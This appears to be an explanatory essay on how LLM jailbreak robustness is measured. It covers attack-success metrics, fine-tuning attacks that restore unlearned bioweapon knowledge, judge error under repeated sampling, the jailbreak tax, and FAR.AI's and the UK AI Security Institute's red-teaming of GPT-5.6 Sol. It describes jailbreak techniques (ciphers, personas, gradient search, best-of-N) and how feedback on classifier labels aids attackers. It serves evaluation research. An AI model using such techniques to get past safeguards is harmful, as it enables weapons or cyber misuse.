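The nine models in Ehghaghi and colleagues' study rank in nearly the same order by attack success rate under templates and under gradient search, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the two attacks put two of those models, Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, in opposite orders. A test that uses little compute can therefore rank a group of models well and still be wrong about the one comparison a developer wants to make, such as whether last month's safety training helped.

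### Changing the weights to see what prompts might find

Tests like these take little compute and estimate how a model would do against known attacks. Estimating what an unknown attack might achieve is harder, because known attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the worst case by giving the attacker more power than any real user of a closed model would have.

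The extra power is *tampering*, which means changing the model's weights or internal activity instead of its input. The simplest kind is *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training. If a model can't do something dangerous even after someone has trained it to, a clever prompt probably won't make it do so.

Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks on the input and six kinds of tampering, and measured the result on a multiple-choice test.

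Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The unlearning method with the best overall score reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best input attack raised accuracy only to 28%, so a tester who tried only input attacks could reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and needed less computation than the leading input attacks.

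On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. The researchers then tried a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of them had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. This is a good record against an attack that was new to the method, but the five exceptions make the fine-tuning result a cautious estimate rather than a true upper bound on the success of input attacks. One fine-tuning run explores only one way of changing the model, and a prompt may work by a route that the run didn't cover.

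The estimate can also be far too cautious. The gap between 28% and 66% may mean either that some undiscovered prompt would recover the knowledge or that only retraining can. The difference hardly matters for an open model, because anyone can retrain it. For a closed model, a low score after tampering is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a prompt could recover the knowledge.

In this study, one unlearning method held the test score to a low 36% after every attack, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluent text. An evaluation of this kind therefore has to check whether the model still works. *TamperBench (2026)*, a later toolkit that collects tampering attacks and defences, measures both harmful answers and general ability after an attack.

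Some milder forms of tampering were better at predicting the success of input attacks than at bounding it. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text and deleting some of the weights both tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well all 11 attacks did, so the attacks seem to exploit a few shared weaknesses. This may be why attacks that need little computing can predict the results of those that need more.

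However, the evidence is narrow. Every model was a version of Llama 3 8B. In a separate test of nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks, but the correlations were unclear. Tampering also tests only the model, not any filter placed in front of it, and many commercial systems use such a filter to help stop attacks.

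### When a cheap test is enough

If an attack that uses little compute often succeeds, the model isn't robust. When templates succeed on 86% of requests in a few seconds each, for example, an attack that uses more compute would only refine the measured success rate.

Tests that take little compute also suit decisions where there are many candidates to compare and a mistake would do little harm. A developer with 30 copies of a model from different points in its training can use direct prompting or an embedding-space attack to choose the three most promising, then run the compute-heavy attacks on those. It makes sense to run both kinds of test on a few of the copies first and check that the results agree.

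Attacks that need little compute are poor predictors of robustness when the developer has trained the model against similar attacks. SafeRL had been trained on attacks in ordinary language, so the rewriting attack made it look more robust than it was. Direct prompting is even more prone to this problem, because a developer can easily train a model to refuse plain harmful requests without making it any harder to trick. The 33 models in the proxy study showed little sign of the problem, but nobody had trained them to do well on that test.

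A low score on a test that uses little compute can't support a claim that a model is safe. To support that claim, a tester needs either strong attacks adapted to the target or a tampering test that also gives a low score, although exceptions like the five in the study by Che and colleagues are still possible with the tampering test.

### Should a test limit the attacker's computation?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks that are worth the effort. On this view, a weakness matters only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains, and developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all.

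The two views lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Boreiko and colleagues tested two filters that block unnatural text. The first measures how natural a text is from a table of how often pairs of tokens occur together, and the second uses the target model's own estimate. With either filter in front of Llama 2 7B, an adapted attack succeeded on 62% of requests, compared with 90% with no filter, but the attack on the second filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. By the reasoning in *Risk Under Pressure*, the second filter is better. Boreiko and colleagues say that it creates a false sense of security, because it leaves just as many weaknesses in place and makes them harder for testers to find.

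I find the second verdict more convincing, mainly because the attacks take so little computing time. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, ten steps of gradient search on 200 requests took between three and ten hours on a single graphics processor. That is one to three minutes per request, compared with 9 to 18 seconds for templates or rewriting. The ratio is large, but a wait of three minutes will not deter someone determined enough to attack a model.

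The amount of computing an attack needs is also an unstable measure of security, because it depends on the best attack known at the time. In the sampling study by Beyer and colleagues, drawing more answers cut the computing needed for some existing attacks by a factor of up to 100. Cryptographers rely on work factors because the best-known attacks on a good cipher have improved slowly over decades of public effort, but attacks on language models have no such record so far.

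Another difficulty is that an attacker may not have to repeat the work for each request, because once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it. The accounting already treats the eight templates this way, since it counts the computation for the target's answers but not the hours people spent inventing the disguises.

The case for realistic budgets is stronger when the system's operator sets the limit than when the price of computation does. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting calls to the target. Outsiders can count calls to a closed model even though they don't know how much computation it uses. The company that runs the model can also count calls, limit how fast a user sends them, and suspend accounts that send suspicious ones. Faster processors don't weaken these limits, although an attacker can open more accounts.

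Counting calls also changes the ranking of attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that searches through a branching tree of rewritten prompts had a higher success rate than best-of-N after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). The tree search is therefore the better choice for an attacker likely to be noticed after a few tries, and for a tester imitating one. Someone with the weights on their own computer can easily make many calls, so the ranking at 100 is the relevant one for them.

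An attack can also make fewer calls to the target by doing more computation on the attacker's machine. The attack that needed the fewest calls, about four per request on average, kept the number low by having its own model rewrite each prompt repeatedly before sending it. Converting everything to FLOPs would hide this tradeoff, since only the FLOPs on the target's machine carry a risk of detection.

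A tester can run the strongest available attack until the money runs out and publish the whole curve of success against calls and computation, rather than choosing a single budget in advance. Readers with different threat models can then use different parts of the curve. Someone worried about casual misuse can look at the low-budget end, while someone deciding whether to release a model's weights should look at the high-budget end and assume that success would keep rising beyond it.

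## False successes in tests with stronger attacks

A curve of attack success against budget can rise because the attack finds more real failures or because the judge wrongly flags more harmless responses as harmful. Each extra response is another chance for the judge to make this mistake, so false successes increase with the budget, and the curve doesn't distinguish them from real ones.

### A judge that is wrong 1% of the time

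If a target never gives harmful help but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, a test with one attempt per request would report an ASR of about 1%. With 100 independent attempts per request, the chance of at least one false alarm on each request is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The test would then report an ASR of about 63%, even though no attack had succeeded.

Model A in the first section's table has the same success curve, although it really did fail once in every hundred attempts. The curve alone doesn't show whether the model can be broken or the judge occasionally marks a failed attack as a success.

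To keep false successes below 5% of requests at 100 attempts, the judge may flag no more than about 1 harmless response in 2,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take some 6,000 harmless responses without a single false alarm. Published error rates are far higher. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses, and the lowest false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. (Those sets are rich in borderline answers. A robust target mostly produces plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so the rate per attempt in a real test should be lower.)

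A judge's real mistakes also cluster. If it misreads the answers to a few particular requests, the false successes concentrate on those requests and the inflated ASR levels off.

Missed successes matter less as the number of attempts per request grows. A judge that catches only 6% of harmful responses is nearly useless with one attempt, but if a request yields 50 harmful responses, the judge will flag at least one about 95% of the time.

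Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change the result of a test with many attempts. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted 25. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the true number of successes is unknown.

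### People check the flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest human check of such judges. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. A first judge scored the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of the ones it had flagged on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the rated responses. Half of these were harmful, so random guessing would get 50% right.

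Many of the judges did little better than that. On responses to plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own classifier ranged from 45% when the target was Llama 3.1 8B to 58% when the target was a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. The hardest attack to judge also depended on the target, and responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from larger models. Accuracy also varied widely between requests, and keeping only the 41 easiest requests raised the average to 70%.

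A judge's accuracy depends partly on the cut-off. A judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 will flag more responses with a cut-off of 0.3 than with 0.7, catching more harmful responses but also wrongly flagging more harmless ones. The *ROC curve* plots the share of harmful responses caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged, for every cut-off. The area under the curve, or *AUROC*, equals the chance that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

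The AUROC of the judge JailJudge on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.64 for GCG to 0.48 for a variant of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search. At 0.48, the scores are no better than random, so moving the cut-off can't help.

In the audit, people labelled only responses that the first judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. The audit therefore measures how well a second judge can separate the first judge's true successes from its false ones, not whether judges in general do better than chance. This separation matters in a test with many attempts, because the flagged responses determine the score.

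The raters also counted malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful if the model had tried to comply. The false successes were therefore open or indirect refusals, and raters who required working instructions would have found more false successes.

### Robust targets and searches guided by a judge

A judge's *precision* is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful, and it depends on the target as well as the judge. For example, a hypothetical judge might flag every harmful response and 1% of harmless ones. If a weak target gives 100 harmful responses in 1,000, the judge flags those and about 9 harmless ones, so its precision is 92%. If a robust target gives one harmful response in 1,000, the judge flags it and about 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 9%. False successes therefore make up a larger share of flagged responses on the targets that need the strongest attacks, and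 precision measured on a weak model is a poor guide to precision on a robust one.

With repeated sampling, the judge's mistakes accumulate by chance. An attack that uses the judge's score as its objective makes this worse, because a harmless response that the judge mistakes for a harmful one also raises the score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat over the attacks' optimisation steps. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for sampling, because people rated only flagged responses. The ratings therefore can't show how often optimisation turned a refusal into compliance, which is the main effect of these attacks.

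In one comparison of attacks from the audit, best-of-N had the highest ASR according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction suits a search that stops at its first flagged response. If the tester collects several flagged responses per request, it is more likely that at least one is a real success. With a precision of 50% and three flagged responses, the chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, provided the judge's mistakes are independent.

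Beyer and colleagues corrected their sampling results in this way. Some success rates dropped significantly, so a single flagged answer is poor evidence of a real failure. Repeated sampling still found real failures, and it remained far more effective than sampling a single answer. False positives often affected it less, because most runs contained several harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues had checked their flagged responses by hand, so their best-of-N curves don't depend on an unchecked judge either.

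### Which checks help

Using one model to pick the most promising response and another to decide whether it succeeded helps only a little if the two make the same mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this with two models trained in the same way on different samples of similar data, and the ASR fell only modestly compared with using one judge for both steps. Adding more judges has the same weakness. On responses that all the other judges in the audit got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

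Human review works better, and it takes less effort than it might seem to. A test with 200 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each could produce two million responses, but people need to read only the few that the judge flags for each request. When a person rejects a flagged response, the search should resume, since a real success may come later.

The tester should also measure the false-positive rate of the whole procedure at its full budget, including how it selects responses and decides when to stop. Suppose a test with 100 attempts per request counts 80 of 200 requests as broken, and people confirm 50 of them. The attack failed on the other 150 requests, but the procedure counted 30 of those as broken, a false-positive rate of 20%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, an error rate of only about 0.2% per response could cause this, and a judge with that error rate would look excellent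 when validated on single responses.

### From missing refusals to useful answers

Judges also disagree because they measure different things. Early studies often counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The full responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

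Their alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal a score of zero. A language model rates every other response from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness. The method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them, so a response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Compared with people's ratings of 1,361 responses, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on this scale, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people.

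The phrase search remains in use. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them with a phrase search, a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the average success rates for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Phrase search | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
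| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| Nested fiction | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 translation responses from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest on every attack, since the classifier gave translation a far higher success rate than the StrongREJECT instructions did but gave nested fiction a far lower one.

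Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful responses it caught) of 0.974. Three small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but a recall of only 0.06 to 0.65. Multiplying an attack success rate by precision roughly corrects for the classifier's false alarms, but it doesn't correct for the harmful responses that a low-recall judge misses.

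Even a judge's name isn't enough to identify it, because the same instructions can be run with different models. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran StrongREJECT's instructions with GPT-4o mini on 330 responses that contained no explicit refusal, and the judge caught only 26% of the successes. Mu tested StrongREJECT on the same responses with a larger Qwen model, and it came second of six judges, with 93% accuracy. JailMeter, the judge that Huang and colleagues proposed, reached 97% in their own test but ranked below StrongREJECT in Mu's.

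Huang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the response fully answers the original request. By that standard, several attacks did much worse than originally reported. Attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request can turn it into a different question that the target does not refuse. More rounds of rewriting could therefore raise the measured success rate without getting the attacker closer to the original goal.

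### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and the test measures both accurately. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response, as in the example from the first section, fails the first condition. They liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

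Simple repetition can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. In one test, Llama 2 7B received each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a very high randomness setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%, though the judges used to score the responses weren't identical. A new jailbreak scored on its best of 50 tries should therefore first beat 50 plain repetitions.

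Studies may also differ in ways that are easier to overlook, such as whether they tailor an attack to each request or use one template for all of them, and whether they develop the attack on the same requests they test it on. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adds the question of whether an attack has to work more than once. A prompt that succeeds in half of single runs will succeed ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

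The requests may not test what they are labeled as testing. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in the set of 160 and found that only one would clearly break the policy it was supposed to test. Others only asked whether the model could do something, and a model that answers such a question has not necessarily failed.

Sharing a judge doesn't guarantee the second condition. If a target gives harmful responses at a rate α, the expected ASR with one attempt per request is

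expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Let α be 50% for two equally unsafe targets. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first, the ASR will be 60%. If it has 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, the ASR will be 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the second target looks considerably safer.

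The choice of judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. In a 2024 study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24% on a Claude Haiku model and 40% on a Claude Sonnet model. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%.

### Willing but less able

Even when an attack genuinely succeeds, the model's answer may be of little use to the attacker. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse.

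Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only responses in which the jailbreak overcame the refusal. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% right. After PAIR it got about 8% right, a relative drop, or tax, of 91%. Other methods reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and an attack's success rate did not clearly predict its tax. The tax was no lower for larger Llama models than for smaller ones.

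More recent models can keep most of their accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using the best of ten ways to prompt for each answer. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking time lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, and part of the weaker models' loss came from failing to decode it. Under the strongest automated attack on Anthropic's filters, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

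Some of the tax remains. It was larger on questions that required reasoning than on questions that mainly required recall, and in a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. The advice seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that does the least damage, and the average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to the damage done by that one.

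### What a report must state

Here is an invented example of a result that readers could interpret: "We tested the model with its filters on and at its default settings, using 200 requests that its policy forbids. The attacker had black-box access, hadn't seen the requests before, and could get up to 100 responses to each. The judge flagged at least one response for 80 requests, and people confirmed a harmful answer for 50 of those. Trying each request once succeeded on 4 requests, and repeating each one unchanged 100 times succeeded on 20."

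The confirmed rate is 25%, compared with the judge's 40%. The plain repetitions show how much of that 25% an attacker could get without any skill, and the single-attempt rate can be compared with results from studies that made only one attempt.

The report also needs to define success, because the success rate can differ by 90 percentage points depending on whether success means "did not refuse" or "gave a complete answer". It should name the judge, its underlying model, its instructions and its cut-off, and give the judge's precision and recall separately for each target and attack. If the claim is about usable help, the testers should also report the accuracy of jailbroken answers on questions they can mark. They should state how much compute or how many expert hours the attack used, how it chose among responses, when it stopped, and whether anyone adapted it to the target.

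Testers should also keep every response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. The saved data weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates, so the researchers had to run new experiments.

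## GPT-5.6 tested with known attacks and by expert attackers

In July 2026, two organisations' results on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models seemed to conflict. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, and found no universal jailbreak. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours.

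Both results can be right because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, while the Institute's experts could adapt theirs and had inside information about the safeguards. OpenAI was also changing those safeguards while the experts tested them.

### Attacks assembled from 67 techniques

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test, for which they collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it (such as a persona or a false claim of authority), 17 change its form (for instance by encoding it), and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. They rewrote most of the techniques because companies block prompts that have circulated widely.

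The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work. The red teamer didn't tune them to any particular model, so these attacks were static too. The researchers left out methods that search for a weakness by querying the target repeatedly, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets.

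The 360 harmful requests include 72 for each of five kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical requests with hardly any legitimate use, whatever reason the user gives, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. The targets were GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, all tested through the companies' own interfaces, where filters can work alongside the model's training.

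### From 1,500 candidates to universal jailbreaks

Trying every attack on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model. Timm and colleagues used a three-stage funnel instead, and judged each attack separately for each model and kind of harm:

1. They try every attack on 8 requests of each kind. An attack goes forward if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. They try the survivors on 24 new requests of that kind. An attack goes forward if it succeeds on at least 12.
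3. They try the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeds on at least 54 of them (75%) counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and kind of harm.

The first stage needs 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number, and rejects very few effective attacks. An attack that works on 90% of requests passes this stage more than 99.9% of the time. One that works on 30% of requests passes it 19% of the time, and then has a 3% chance of passing the second stage.

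The funnel also protects against a judge's false alarms, because an attack would need dozens of them to be wrongly counted as universal. In a sample of 600 human-labelled responses, FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful, a rate far too low to produce a false universal jailbreak.

Missed successes are a bigger problem, because the judge missed 23.6% of them overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of biological successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and reach the 75% threshold only about 8% of the time. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because the same judge rated ten expert-built attacks on the older Grok 4.3 as universal in biology. It probably misses fewer of the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for all four models in FAR.AI's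 cost table is weaker evidence of robustness than the zeros for other kinds of harm.

The judge's misses are less of a worry for the best-defended models. Human reviewers read 200 randomly chosen responses from two of these models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

### Two ways to count the cost

FAR.AI's headline figure is the amount spent on random search against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. It was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, so the total cost was about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

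An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but wants to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of finding and confirming a first one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and extends the test to 103 only for those that pass. The full test is large enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with the usual error rates. If a tenth of candidates pass the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 requests to find one, which cost $87.50 at 10 cents each.

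The last factor raises the cost when the successful attacks are very similar. That is questionable for an attacker who picks candidates at random, because the expected number of attempts depends only on how many candidates work. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block a group of similar attacks with one fix.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak, outside biology |
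|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

Both weaker models broke for under $300 by the first method, but only Grok did by the second. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

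This table counts jailbreaks that are universal for at least one kind of harm. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the stronger claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The paper doesn't support this, since it reports no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a limit set by the size of the search. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks shows, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. Among 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still remain.

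Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The calculation sets a minimum only for the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. If 0.3% of candidate attacks worked, one attacker in ten would find a working one within 35 tries and spend about a tenth of the average. The figure is also the same for every model and kind of harm where the search found nothing, although the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. It is best read as showing that finding a universal jailbreak would take more than this search could detect, not as an estimate of the actual cost.

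These sums exclude the labour of building the toolkit and the risk of losing an account. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models on 9 July, says the company may suspend or ban accounts that show a pattern of dangerous requests.

### A minimum standard, and Google's reply

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of these attacks can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Failing is strong evidence of poor safeguards, because the attacks are widely known and other companies already use defences that stop them, but Timm and colleagues stress that passing is much weaker evidence of good safeguards.

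The standard also doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. This matters for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI chose strict cyber safeguards and accepts that they hinder some harmless users.

According to WIRED, Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, replied that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity.

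That is a reasonable objection to reading the leaderboard as a ranking of overall danger. FAR.AI chose realistic requests over extreme ones, which may be easier for filters to catch, and it did not check whether the answers were accurate. But the objection does little to excuse the result. Two competing models withstood the same 1,500 attacks on the same requests, and 231 of the 500 expert-built attacks were universal on Gemini for at least one kind of harm.

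The random attacks alone would have revealed this difference. For Grok and Gemini, ranking the ten combinations of model and kind of harm by average success rate gives nearly the same order for random attacks as for expert-built ones (rank correlation 0.93). The expert mostly raised success rates where random attacks had already found weaknesses. A developer could therefore use random attacks to find which areas need work before paying for an expert.

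For the stronger models, neither set of attacks was strong enough. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessors of Sol and Fable 5, and found no universal jailbreak on either. With four models at zero, the test can't show whether the newer ones are any more robust. An adaptive attack does separate some of them. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a branching search that rewrites its prompts broke 8.5% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. (Its newer sibling Fable 5.1 did worse, at 8.8%, but faced a different attacking model.)

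### The Institute's tests before launch

The UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds. After each round, it reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which improved the safeguards before the next round.

The attacks targeted a system with several layers of defense. OpenAI trains the model to refuse and monitors its internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model checks them and blocks dangerous answers.

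The testers could see far more of this system than a customer can. OpenAI showed them the reasoning of the model that reviews flagged conversations, the exact wording of its policy, and the classifiers' labels in real time. This level of access, between black-box and white-box, is usually called grey-box. The labels are especially useful because an attacker can tell from them which layer blocked an attempt.

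In every round the experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, including some that worked throughout long agentic tasks. The system card says that these jailbreaks "often" took only hours to develop, and that the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

Long tasks are a harder test for jailbreaks than FAR.AI's, which sent one message and at most a few scripted follow-ups. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who must get past the safeguards again on every turn will struggle. For example, if a jailbreak has a 75% chance of working on each turn and a single block ends the task, it will last 20 turns only about 0.3% of the time. Real attackers can retry, but a jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's threshold might be of little use for a long cyberattack. The Institute's jailbreaks didn't have this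 limitation.

OpenAI ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. The model's own training therefore offered practically no resistance to this attack, and the system around the model stopped it.

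The zero applies only to that attack. The Institute's testers kept finding new jailbreaks after OpenAI had responded to earlier ones, so fixing a known attack is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones.

### Whether both tests had the same target

They tested the same model, but probably not the same safeguards. The dates make this likely:

- From 3 June, four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI adjusted the safeguards in response.
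- On 26 June, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records, a small group of trusted partners got access.
- By the general launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks that the Institute had reported.
- In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI tested the released model.

FAR.AI therefore probably faced stronger safeguards than the Institute did. A later release adds little uncertainty, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes a new version of Sol with the same set of safeguards as in July.

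The fixes are unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to the system card, the Institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 had also shown the same pattern a few months earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including ones where the model acted as an agent over several turns. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says this took six hours. FAR.AI later found nothing on GPT-5.5 with static attacks either.

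(OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the Institute's finding too, and the Institute could not verify the final configuration. So in neither case did both kinds of attack meet a target that is known to be identical.)

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Released GPT-5.6 Sol | Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol before launch |
| Attacks | 1,500 static combinations | Expert attacks, developed over several rounds |
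| Access | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Task | One request, sometimes with a scripted follow-up | Includes long tasks as an agent |
| Reported result | No universal jailbreak for any of five kinds of harm | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

FAR.AI's result implies that an attacker who tries random combinations of known techniques will probably have to try hundreds before finding a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. It also shows that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protection that two competitors had. It gives no estimate of how long a skilled, adaptive attacker would need.

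The Institute's result shows that skilled people with detailed feedback could repeatedly defeat the cyber safeguards as they stood before launch. It doesn't show that an outsider could do so within hours, or that GPT-5.6 was as weak as Gemini. The Institute's test has the opposite problem to FAR.AI's. Its experts break every system they examine, so the test can rank systems only by how much effort each one takes to break.

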